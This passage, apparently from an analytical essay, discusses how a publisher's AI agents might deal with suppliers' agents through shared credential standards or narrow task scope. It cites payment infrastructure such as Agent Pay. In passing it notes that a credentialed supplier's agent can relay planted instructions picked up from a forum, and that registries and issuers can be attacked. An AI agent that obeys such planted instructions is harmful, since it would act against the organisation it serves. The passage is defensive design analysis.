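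Shared standards keep an agent more useful but leave it fewer parties to deal with. If eight of forty paper sellers meet the publisher's standard, and the cheapest of them charges £940 a tonne instead of £900, the publisher pays over 4% more for paper. It also has to pay for checking credentials and keeping its own up to date. Small sellers may not find it worthwhile to join. Attackers can also target the registries and issuers that the standards depend on.

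Some of this infrastructure exists for payments. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This helps establish who authorised a payment, but it does not show that either agent is free of planted instructions. A mill with valid credentials can still pass on planted instructions that its agent picked up from a forum.

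Narrow scope therefore suits high-volume tasks where answers are standard and the organisation cannot choose its counterparties, such as customer service, claims forms and reading public posts. Admission by shared standards would not work well for the publisher's customer service, because an undeclared personal agent can enter through the interface for people, and the publisher cannot demand agent credentials from human readers. It suits purchasing and negotiation better, because the publisher can choose its suppliers and its agent needs room to compare offers and agree terms. The publisher would still keep its spending limits, because a supplier's agent may be compromised between joining and sending a quote.
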